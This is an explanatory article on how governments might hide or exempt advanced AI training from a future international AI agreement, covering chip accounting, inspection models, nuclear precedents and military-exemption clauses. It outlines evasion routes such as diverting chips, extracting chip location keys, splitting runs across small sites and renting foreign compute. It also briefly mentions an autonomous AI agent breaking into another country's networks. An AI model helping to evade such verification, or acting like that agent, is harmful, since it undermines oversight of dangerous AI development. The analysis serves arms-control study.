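# Covert government and military AI projects outside declared, verified facilities

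## What a covert state AI project would be

A covert state AI project develops advanced artificial intelligence that a government hides from other governments after promising them it would limit such work. The promise would be part of an AI agreement, a treaty or other deal in which states restrict the training or use of advanced AI systems and accept checks on one another. No such agreement is in force in December 2026, so analysis of how states might cheat on one relies on technical proposals, models and the record of older arms control. Under the usual proposal, each state reports its large data centers and opens them to the other parties or to an international inspectorate. A data center that a state has reported and opened in this way is a declared facility.

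Checks inside a declared facility produce evidence only about that facility. Human inspectors can count the chips, devices on the cables can record the traffic between them, and an AI system that both sides trust can review the logs. Even if all of this works perfectly, the other parties learn nothing about a second building that the state left off its list. A government that meant to cheat would have every reason to follow the rules at its declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere, either on chips it never reported or in military and state-owned computing facilities that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

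### Chips, clusters and thresholds

Developers train the AI systems at issue by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system's output fits a very large body of data. This process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Ordinary processors are far too slow for it, so developers use AI chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. They connect thousands of these chips into a cluster, where the chips work on the same run and constantly exchange intermediate results. A cluster of that size needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and the building that provides them is called an AI data center. An undeclared cluster is a set of linked AI chips that a state should have reported but did not.

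Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a chip the American company Nvidia announced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps 40 percent of that in practice.

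A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which an agreement bans, licenses or monitors an activity. Domestic rules have also used such thresholds. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American executive order of 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10²⁶. At 40 percent efficiency, 5,000 H100s running for ninety days perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and about a sixth of the American one. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same period would take about 32,000 H100-equivalents.

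Thresholds measure danger only crudely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use them as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write rules about danger itself. They also warn that better algorithms make verification harder, and that a future agreement may have to cover activity after the main training run, including inference (running the finished system). A state that hides a modest cluster may therefore be able to do more with it each year.

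### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of undeclared facilities decades ago, and their terms are worth borrowing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It requires a state's declaration to be correct, meaning that what it reports is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. According to IAEA training material, correctness supports the finding that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness supports the finding that no undeclared material exists.

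The IAEA's standard inspection treaties, called comprehensive safeguards agreements, give it the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). Inspection practice lagged behind this obligation. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin says that inspectors began by checking the correctness of a state's first report, and that nobody can deal effectively with completeness "without a high level of co-operation with the State". The agency uncovered Iraq's covert weapons program in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that verification under the agreements should cover both correctness and completeness (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021).

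Completeness is still much the harder of the two to certify. For 2024, the IAEA counted 137 states that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, a supplementary treaty that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any undeclared material or activities existed, which is not an accusation that they did. An established inspectorate with extra legal powers could therefore certify completeness for little more than half of the states that had granted them, and an AI inspectorate would start without the IAEA's staff or records.

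*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, divides the task for AI along similar lines. It considers computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and requires checks that hold up against a state determined to conceal what it does. The first goal, correctness, is to verify that declared uses comply with the rules. This means checking that models were developed as the state claims, and that models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. The second goal is to verify that there are no undeclared uses. Inspectors must account for everything that known data centers do and establish that nobody has hidden a data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

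A state's declaration can be incomplete in two ways. It can omit a forbidden job run in a declared facility, or it can omit an entire data center. The first is easier to detect because inspectors can compare the facility's available chip-hours with those the declared jobs would have used, and ask about any gap. They cannot make this comparison at a hidden data center.

A covert project is outside the declared facilities that inspectors visit, so evidence of it has to come from other sources. One is chip accounting, which compares the number of chips produced with the number declared, retired and inspected to see how many are missing. States also have national technical means, their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which they can use without the other side's permission. An agreement could provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites.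 People who work on a secret project may also talk. Scher and Thiergart would put more weight on tracking chips than on hunting for secret data centers. They argue that such sites may be hard to detect and that advances in training methods let several sites act as one, whereas the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to watch. Tracking chips makes counts at declared facilities useful for detecting hidden ones, since a chip that an inspector has seen in place cannot be in a hidden cluster. But working out how many chips are missing also requires an accurate figure for total production.

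### Covert and exempt

A covert AI project breaches an agreement, while an exempt project is AI development that the agreement's text leaves outside its limits or inspections, usually because it is military or national security work. A classified defense laboratory that the text exempts may be as closely guarded as any illegal program, but the state that runs it still complies with the agreement.

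Exempt and covert projects call for different remedies. An exempt project violates no rule, so better detection does not help, and the other parties can only negotiate a narrower exemption. This is possible in principle, since Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules that their methods might verify. A covert project breaks an existing rule, and the difficulty is detecting it.

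The wording of an agreement also determines how much the other side must prove. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may never see the forbidden activity, only a state's refusal to cooperate, and that an agreement could define such a refusal as a procedural violation. A duty to declare could work the same way. If failing to report a cluster is a breach, a party that finds an unreported one need not show what the state was training on it, which would be very difficult from outside the building.

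### The routes open to a state

A government that wants computing beyond the reach of inspectors has five ways of getting it, and it could combine them.

The least expensive way to run a covert project is to use an exemption in the agreement. The state buys chips lawfully and installs them in a military or state-owned data center that is publicly known but closed to inspectors. Whether the project is a breach depends largely on what the agreement exempts. If it exempts only military purposes, training a forbidden general system at a defense site is a breach. If it exempts the whole site, the same training may be legal, and even if it isn't, the bar on inspections that protects permitted work also hides it.

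Diversion means moving chips from a reported or lawful channel to an unreported one. In the scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors first locate the chips, through the state's reports and site visits or by monitoring the factories, and then monitor them with cameras or with features on the chip that confirm its location. A state could cheat at the first step by leaving some chips out of its report, most likely any it had already smuggled in. Later it could list working chips as scrapped, or defeat the location check. That check measures how quickly a chip responds to servers around the world and relies on a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

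A state with its own semiconductor industry could also make chips and not report them. The narrow supply chain that helps inspectors elsewhere may not last in such a state. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Chinese buyers are ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may import under license, because China is building its own supply. He adds that China is probably many years behind, though he was defending American chip policy when he said it. If Chinese production grows, Nvidia's sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories to count the rest.

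A state could get around any rule that monitors only large data centers by spreading the work over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a site with 5,000 chips, which looks too small to matter but could join others in one large run. On the arithmetic above, six or seven such sites would together pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about ninety days if the run lost no efficiency by being split up. In practice it would lose some, because long-distance links are slow. Scher and Thiergart therefore think it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small data centers. They also propose physically capping the outside connection of each group of, say, 128 chips at a level that is enough for answering users but not for joint training, though this helps only with chips that inspectors can reach. Chips within a group could still communicate quickly with each other.

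Finally, a state could rent computing power over the internet. A government acting through a front company could train a model in a third country without owning any chips. If the host country is outside the agreement, nobody has declared the data center. If the host is a party and has declared it, the violation is undeclared work at a known site, and inspectors would have to find out who the customer was and what the customer ran. The United States already restricts this route, and on November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. According to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), Beijing replied that the restrictions violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures. The dispute is over export controls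 and doesn't show how much computing a state could rent unnoticed.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to anything that inspectors could check. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The US government calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Analysts who spoke to the US-funded broadcaster VOA expected the two governments to use the channel to notify each other of incidents, such as an autonomous AI agent breaking into the other country's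 networks. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report such incidents. Because each government chooses what to send, the channel would not reveal a project that one of them was hiding.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, so that no major military operation starts without a person taking part. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, and neither rules nor a method of checking them have appeared. Trump announced that he and Xi would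 establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

A promise of this sort, even if faithfully kept, would not address covert projects, because it concerns who decides on a military operation. It does not limit what either state may train or require either to declare chips or sites, so there are no declarations to check for correctness or completeness. A secret government AI program in either country today breaches no AI agreement, because none exists. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times from shortly before the Shenzhen meeting.

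Auditing has advanced further inside the United States. On December 3 the White House and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, set dates for carrying out an accord on AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is due to have an external auditor by the end of the month. The accord is domestic and gives foreign governments no view of American data centers. Its signatories are companies, so the auditors would not examine computing that the government runs for itself.

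## Three views on whether secret state projects defeat an AI agreement

People who have studied the problem disagree about how much a secret government project would damage an agreement. Some expect the other parties to catch it, or expect it to be too small to matter. Others think that no set of checks can rule out cheating by a determined state. A third possible view is that governments won't need to hide anything, because they will exclude military computing from the agreement from the start and can legally do the restricted work there.

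### The other parties would catch a hidden project, or it would be too small to matter

The optimistic case rests on five premises.

1. Nearly all advanced AI chips are in large data centers or passed through a few companies whose records show where they went, and new ones come from a few factories that the parties can watch. A hidden stock would therefore start small and stay small (see "How many AI chips a state could keep off the books").
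2. A cluster large enough to matter needs so much electricity, cooling and construction that other states would notice it (see "Whether a hidden data center could be found by its power, heat and buildings").
3. Inspectors who can demand access to undeclared sites can follow up such signs before the project is finished (see "What undeclared nuclear sites show about inspection").
4. The project needs many skilled people, and some of them would reveal it (see "Whether insiders would reveal it").
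5. With the few chips that escape all this, a state could not overtake the open projects in the time that matters (see "What a hidden project could achieve, and what its discovery would change").

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, based its proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* on this reasoning. The proposal is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental work, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal's release on July 9. In its announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction.

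The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips, among them Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments first order these companies to ship new chips only to licensed customers, and both send auditors to check. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. Finally, the governments move almost all the chips into licensed sites where each side can audit the other, using monitoring equipment that Alexander thinks would take one or two years to get ready.

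Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. The untraced chips therefore limit how long the deal can safely run, which is one reason the plan allows only until about 2040 to make advanced AI safe. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, says that about 99 percent of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare. That figure describes where computing power is today, not how much of it inspectors could trace if a government tried to hide it. He also estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

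In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the team calls its modeling of covert projects a "current best guess" and invites more research. Readers of the announcement raised a more basic problem, that researchers might discover a much more efficient way to train AI. One considered a rival scheme in which American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories but publish nothing. The reader pointed out that if such a discovery were made there, both governments would know of it, and each could run superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge. The discovery would also undermine any agreement that relies on counting chips.

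The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, has drafted a stricter agreement that tries to deal with this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40 percent efficiency, would need about eighteen days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper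 one.

Scher and colleagues want intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to search for existing chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, informants and challenge inspections. They do not trust states to hand over their chips voluntarily, since each side would assume that the other was holding some back. They also think that watching chip factories is not enough, because the chips that already exist might be sufficient to train a dangerous system. They believe large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but governments may build them once they understand what is at stake, which would make the agreement harder to verify.

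MIRI's low thresholds leave a wide safety margin, but they also make a violation easier to hide. About 320 H100s, or forty standard servers of eight chips each, could perform 10²⁴ operations in ninety days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a state could match the results of today's 10²⁴ run with about 3.7 × 10²² operations, which twelve H100s could perform in ninety days. The draft lets a group of chips that small go unmonitored. For this reason it also restricts research into better training methods, and MIRI concedes that without such restrictions any tolerable system of checks would last only a few years.

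### Why several checks are better than one, and when they fail together

If a cheating state must get past several checks, no single one has to be reliable. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own. The layers help in different ways against a hidden data center than at a declared one, where the chips can be examined.

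| Layer | What it offers against a hidden cluster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Chips stop working without regular confirmation that their owner is complying | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Taps on the cables between chips | None directly; paired with tracking of chips from factory to scrapyard | Older chips have no tracked history |
| Sensors for power and heat | None directly; paired with sealed servers that refuse forbidden work | The seal must survive an owner who wants to break it |
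| Whistleblower programs | Staff report the project | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions expose the project | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Counterintelligence; hard for third parties to confirm |

The technical layers are not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. Fixing insecure chips could mean replacing them, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner. Satellite images and inspections of suspect sites are not layers in this scheme because a well-hidden site could defeat them. However, hiding a site from satellites may require specialist contractors who could reveal it.

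Suppose that each of the six layers had a 40 percent chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If the layers were independent, so that one's failure didn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance that all six missed it would be 0.6⁶, or about 5 percent, and the chance of discovery would be about 95 percent. Now suppose that half of all cheating governments confine the project to a small, closely watched group. Each layer has a 10 percent chance of exposing a cluster run by one of these careful governments and a 70 percent chance of exposing one run by the others. The average for each layer is still 40 percent, but the overall chance of discovery falls to about 73 percent, and a government that knows it belongs to the careful half faces only a 47 percent chance of discovery.

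The three layers that depend on people are especially likely to fail together, because the same vetting and surveillance would protect against whistleblowers, interviewers and spies. Some of the technical layers also share a weakness, because a chip can block forbidden work only if somebody first made sure it had the right features, which requires finding the factories and older clusters by other means. Dependence between layers can also help the inspectors, because a government needs engineers to tamper with chips, and those engineers could then reveal the project.

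Adding layers of verification also doesn't help if they miss the route a cheat would take. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so the whole system is about as strong as the checks on that route. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only half of hidden clusters, a state that builds a hidden cluster faces a 50 percent chance of discovery.

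### No agreement can rule out a determined state

Skeptics accept that several checks are better than one. Their argument is about how much checking states will allow.

1. A government that knows how the checks work can look for ways around them, so some doubt about hidden chips and sites always remains (see "How many AI chips a state could keep off the books" and "Whether a hidden data center could be found by its power, heat and buildings").
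2. Reducing that doubt requires access that also exposes secrets a rival could use. States will refuse such access before the doubt is small enough to ignore (see "What undeclared nuclear sites show about inspection").
3. A project small enough to fit within the remaining doubt could still be dangerous (see "What a hidden project could achieve, and what its discovery would change").

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models the conflict between checking and secrecy as a bargain between an inspecting state and a state that might arm. In each round, the inspecting state either offers to divide whatever the two are disputing or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The other state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest in arms secretly. If the investment succeeds within the round,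 the balance of power shifts; otherwise, any monitors may detect it.

A deal must meet two requirements. Monitoring has to be good enough that secret arming does not pay, which the model expresses as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

λ is the chance that a secret investment succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that monitors detect the investment if it has not succeeded. S is the two states' combined savings from keeping the deal rather than letting it collapse. W is what the cheating state could obtain once armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of arming. δ, slightly below one, discounts the next round. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The other requirement, security, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

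The two requirements can conflict, as in this invented example. Suppose everything in dispute, over all future rounds, is worth 10 points, and δ is 0.9. Secret arming uses up 0.2 points and succeeds one time in five, after which the armed state can demand 8 points. Without a deal the two states fight, which leaves the inspecting state with 5 points and the other with 3, so fighting destroys 2. With satellites alone, the inspecting state catches secret arming 10 percent of the time. The expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.2, or 0.70. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 2, or 0.50, so cheating is worthwhile and no deal is possible.

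Suppose inspectors are now allowed in and raise the chance of detection to 50 percent. At a civilian data center they learn little that is militarily useful, so an attack becomes worth 5.5 points to the inspectors' government and leaves the inspected government with 2.5. On a military base they learn much more, and the values become 7 and 1.

| | Satellites only | Inspectors at civilian sites | Inspectors on military bases |
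|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching secret arming | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Cheat's expected gain | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Cheat's expected loss | 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Value of attacking next round (safe limit: 5.6) | 4.50 | 4.95 | 6.30 |
| Result | Cheating pays | Deal holds | Inspecting state would attack |

The safe limit depends on how much is left to divide. The two states have 9 points to divide from the next round onward, and the inspected state could get 3.4 of them by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. That leaves at most 5.6 for the inspecting state, but when inspections cover military bases, it could expect 6.3 from an attack. Giving the inspectors less access does not solve the problem. If exposure rises in step with detection, inspections of its bases are safe for the inspected state only while the chance of detection stays below about 34 percent, but deterring it from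 cheating requires a chance of about 46 percent.

This result supports the skeptics about military sites, but the model also weakens the case for demanding certain detection. At the civilian sites in the example, a 26 percent chance of detection per round would be enough. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and that it would never need perfect detection. An agreement can therefore work even if a determined state might cheat undetected, provided that cheating isn't worth the risk. The model adds to the skeptics' case by showing that the inspecting state would have difficulty promising not to exploit what it learns.

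Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would expose its weaknesses, and France would not accept limits without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Three well-chosen cases can show that the problem is real, but not how often it prevents an agreement. They also don't settle whether limits on AI could be verified without inspections. A large cluster is conspicuous, like a warship, but it looks the same whether it is training a permitted system or a forbidden one.

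In *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the defense publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that in AI the two requirements make each other harder to meet over time. An inspected state worries about what a rival could infer from its chip records, such as how fast the state could mobilize its computing or which sites do national-security work. It therefore restricts the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement point to that doubt and demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better analysis does not end the cycle, because a tool that finds a forbidden training run in the data can also find secrets there.

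Daley's precedent is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed inspections. The Soviet Union proposed three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban.

His own example for AI is less demanding than the agreements Plan A and MIRI propose. It would require the United States and China to declare large training runs and let monitors watch them, without limiting what either may train. He does not consider the attempt hopeless, and proposes monitoring equipment that reports only on compliance, with records that let the inspected state check what information left the building. He also wants independent tests of claimed evasion methods, so that opponents cannot treat every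 imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not stop it, and says it remains conjecture whether such filtering would hold up against a state.

The optimists have a partial reply on hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues note that the location of a data center is less sensitive than the models and code inside it, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A state could therefore reveal where its chips are and how many it has without revealing what they do. The reply is weaker when inspectors suspect an undeclared building. They can't establish that a windowless hall on an air base is not an AI cluster without going in or finding another way to see inside.

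### States will keep military computing outside the deal

The case that exempt projects would do more damage than covert ones needs three premises.

1. Governments will not admit foreign inspectors to computing that serves their armed forces and intelligence agencies, and will insist on an exemption before they sign (see "Military exemptions and state-owned computing").
2. The exempt sites will contain more chips than a state could hope to hide (see "Military exemptions and state-owned computing" and "How many AI chips a state could keep off the books").
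3. The same chips and methods can train a civilian or a military system, so a state could develop what the agreement was meant to prevent inside an exempt site (see "What a hidden project could achieve, and what its discovery would change").

Most of the support for this argument comes from Coe and Vaynman and from Daley, although its conclusion appears in neither work. The model predicts that inspection is most dangerous to the inspected state when its facilities are military, as in the last column of the table. Governments in that position have often signed a narrower agreement instead of abandoning the effort. After talks failed in early 1963, the negotiators signed a test ban later that year that left out underground explosions, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

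Even a small exemption for military sites could put more computing beyond inspectors' reach than concealment would. Plan A estimates that 1.5 percent of a country's chips would go untraced, and an exemption covering 5 percent would put more than three times as much computing out of reach. It would also make hidden clusters harder to find, because a government could claim that missing chips were on a military base. Inspectors couldn't check that claim unless the agreement at least let them count the chips there.

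The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a counterexample. It eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles and included inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a change in how the two governments judged the risk of inspections, which had seemed severe in the first round of negotiations and mild in the second. Governments can therefore overcome the obstacle of military secrecy when they expect an inspection to expose little else. MIRI's proposal would not exempt militaries. The exceptions that Scher and colleagues describe are for safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and their summary of the 16-chip limit makes no allowance for military owners. It is unclear whether any major power would sign on those terms, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist today.

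An exemption for AI may be harder to keep within clear limits than those for missiles or underground tests were. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. A government could therefore move a civilian project under military control and keep the same chips and staff, or expand a site that was already exempt. Drafters could cap the number of exempt chips, but the cap would do little unless someone could count them.

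### Where the views part

Optimists and skeptics disagree about how much a state could do with the chips that escape verification, and about how long the agreement has to last. Both accept that cheating can't be ruled out. Plan A expects some chips to escape, and Daley asks only that cheating be detectable early enough to respond. A hidden stock of chips that is harmless for ten years may be dangerous after twenty if training methods keep improving. Plan A is meant to finish before then, but MIRI's halt could last much longer, so it depends on slowing research as well as on finding chips.

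They also differ on whether a government's secrecy can defeat several checks at once. Even mediocre checks add up to a strong deterrent if their failures are largely independent. But if one disciplined security service can silence the staff, mislead the interviewers and keep out the spies, adding more checks of the same kind does little. The answer depends on what has happened in past large secret programs, so neither side can settle the question by designing better equipment.

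The argument about exemptions is compatible with either of the other two views. Even if inspectors were very good at finding hidden clusters, a state could train a forbidden system on a base they had agreed not to enter. A government's willingness to let foreigners count its military chips, even without seeing what the chips run, would therefore be better evidence of an agreement's value than its promise not to hide any chips.

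## Military exemptions and state-owned computing

If an AI agreement exempts national security work, a government that has signed it could avoid inspection by calling the work at a facility military, without having to hide the building. Its defense ministry could sign a contract with the company that runs a large declared facility, post guards at the gate and tell the inspectorate that the site now handles classified material. How far this would work depends on the wording of the exemption. Several existing clauses on military uses of regulated technologies, two of them for AI, differ in what they exempt, who decides whether a project qualifies and whether anyone can check.

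### What existing clauses exempt

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems sold, installed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of entity, including private contractors. Because of the word "exclusively", a system that also has civilian customers stays under the Act. Nobody has to apply for the exemption or register its use, so in practice the developer or the government decides that a system qualifies, though a regulator or court might disagree later. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other EU law may limit the exception, and that national security is hard to separate from public security.

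According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, the exclusion rests partly on the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and partly on the fact that international law governs defense policy. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, has written a convention on AI that other countries may also join, and it has the same gap. Under Article 3 of the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The draft excludes national defense altogether. The European Commission (2025) describes the same exclusions in the adopted convention and traces the defense exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute.

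Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticizes the national security clause as a "blanket exemption" that applies to companies as well as governments. Each party decides what falls under the clause. The draft requires parties to report how they apply the convention to public authorities and private companies, but not what they exempt. Article 3 also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A large training run is this kind of research, so an arms control agreement that used the same wording would exempt most of what it was meant to limit, even at civilian companies.

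Both European texts protect people from harmful uses of AI, and neither is meant to limit what a rival power can build. Their exclusions therefore do less damage than the same wording would in a US-China agreement. The exclusions are still evidence of what governments ask for, since even allied democracies would not let each other examine their security agencies' AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, has no exemption for armed forces. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with the weapons to deliver them. An army may grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but no more than that purpose justifies. Each state applies this test of purpose and quantity to itself, and the convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations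 or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union exploited this weak enforcement by running a weapons program under civilian cover (see "Whether insiders would reveal it").

An AI agreement that allowed "defensive" military systems would have the same weakness, but worse, because a model that finds software flaws for programmers to repair also finds them for attackers to use. Inspectors can't verify what a state intends to do with its chips, but they can count them, so for AI the test of amount is more useful than the test of purpose.

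### The submarine-fuel clause

Nuclear law has the closest precedent for an exemption that still gives outsiders some information. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members from making nuclear explosives, but lets them use nuclear material for other military purposes, chiefly to power submarines. A submarine reactor runs on enriched uranium and spends months at sea, where inspectors cannot reach it. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement sets out how a state may withdraw the material from inspection.

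The state first informs the agency of the activity and assures it that the use does not conflict with any promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that nobody will make weapons from the material while it is outside safeguards. The two sides then agree on a period or set of circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. During that time the agency must know the total quantity and composition of the material, and any exports of it. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency consents only to the timing, procedures and reporting, and does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

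This division of powers was deliberate. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) draws on the records of the committee that negotiated the text. The agency's Director General had proposed that its Board of Governors, on which member states sit, approve each arrangement. Committee members objected that the treaty did not prohibit such uses, so no state should be able to block an arrangement because it disliked the purpose. They also wanted arrangements to go through quickly. The Director General may consult the Board but does not have to.

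| Clause | What it exempts | Who decides | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes | Developer or government; courts may review | Nothing routinely |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | National security activities, national defense, most research before release | Each party | Nothing; reports need not cover excluded work |
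| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Agents in types and quantities that protective or peaceful purposes justify | Each party | Nothing routinely; parties may consult or complain |
| IAEA safeguards, paragraph 14 | Nuclear material in military uses other than explosives | The state; the agency agrees on timing and reporting | Quantity and composition, but not the use |

Nobody knows yet how well paragraph 14 works. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, from November 2026, notes that no country has concluded an arrangement under it, though Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks. South Korea requested talks in September and held its first technical consultation on October 8. A senior South Korean foreign ministry official said the main difficulty is protecting military secrets while letting the agency verify that nobody diverts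 the fuel. Verifying a military AI cluster poses the same difficulty.

The dispute over who approves the exemption has also resurfaced. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that on November 18 China's ambassador told the Board that all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel. The State Department replied that the agency has the authority to negotiate this itself. Australia, Britain and the United States have taken a middle position on Australia's planned submarines. Their joint statement in June, the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN, Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026), promises that the Director General will send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", and that inspectors will still be able to confirm that Australia has diverted no material and has none undeclared. The arrangement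 is still under negotiation, but inspectors have already visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples.

Paragraph 14 would give an AI agreement less protection than it gives the nuclear one. South Korea plans to fuel its submarines with uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent, and weapons typically need more than 90 percent. A government that diverted such fuel to weapons would have to enrich it further, which takes time and equipment. The chips in a military AI cluster can switch from running a permitted program to training a forbidden one without any comparable step.

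South Korea also has a reason to cooperate that does not come from paragraph 14. It plans to import its enriched uranium, and the ministry official said Washington would not trust Seoul with nuclear material if the talks with the agency went badly. Countries that buy their AI chips from American companies could face the same pressure. The United States could not, and China is increasingly shielded from it, because both can equip their armed forces with chips of their own design.

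### What is known about American and Chinese military computing

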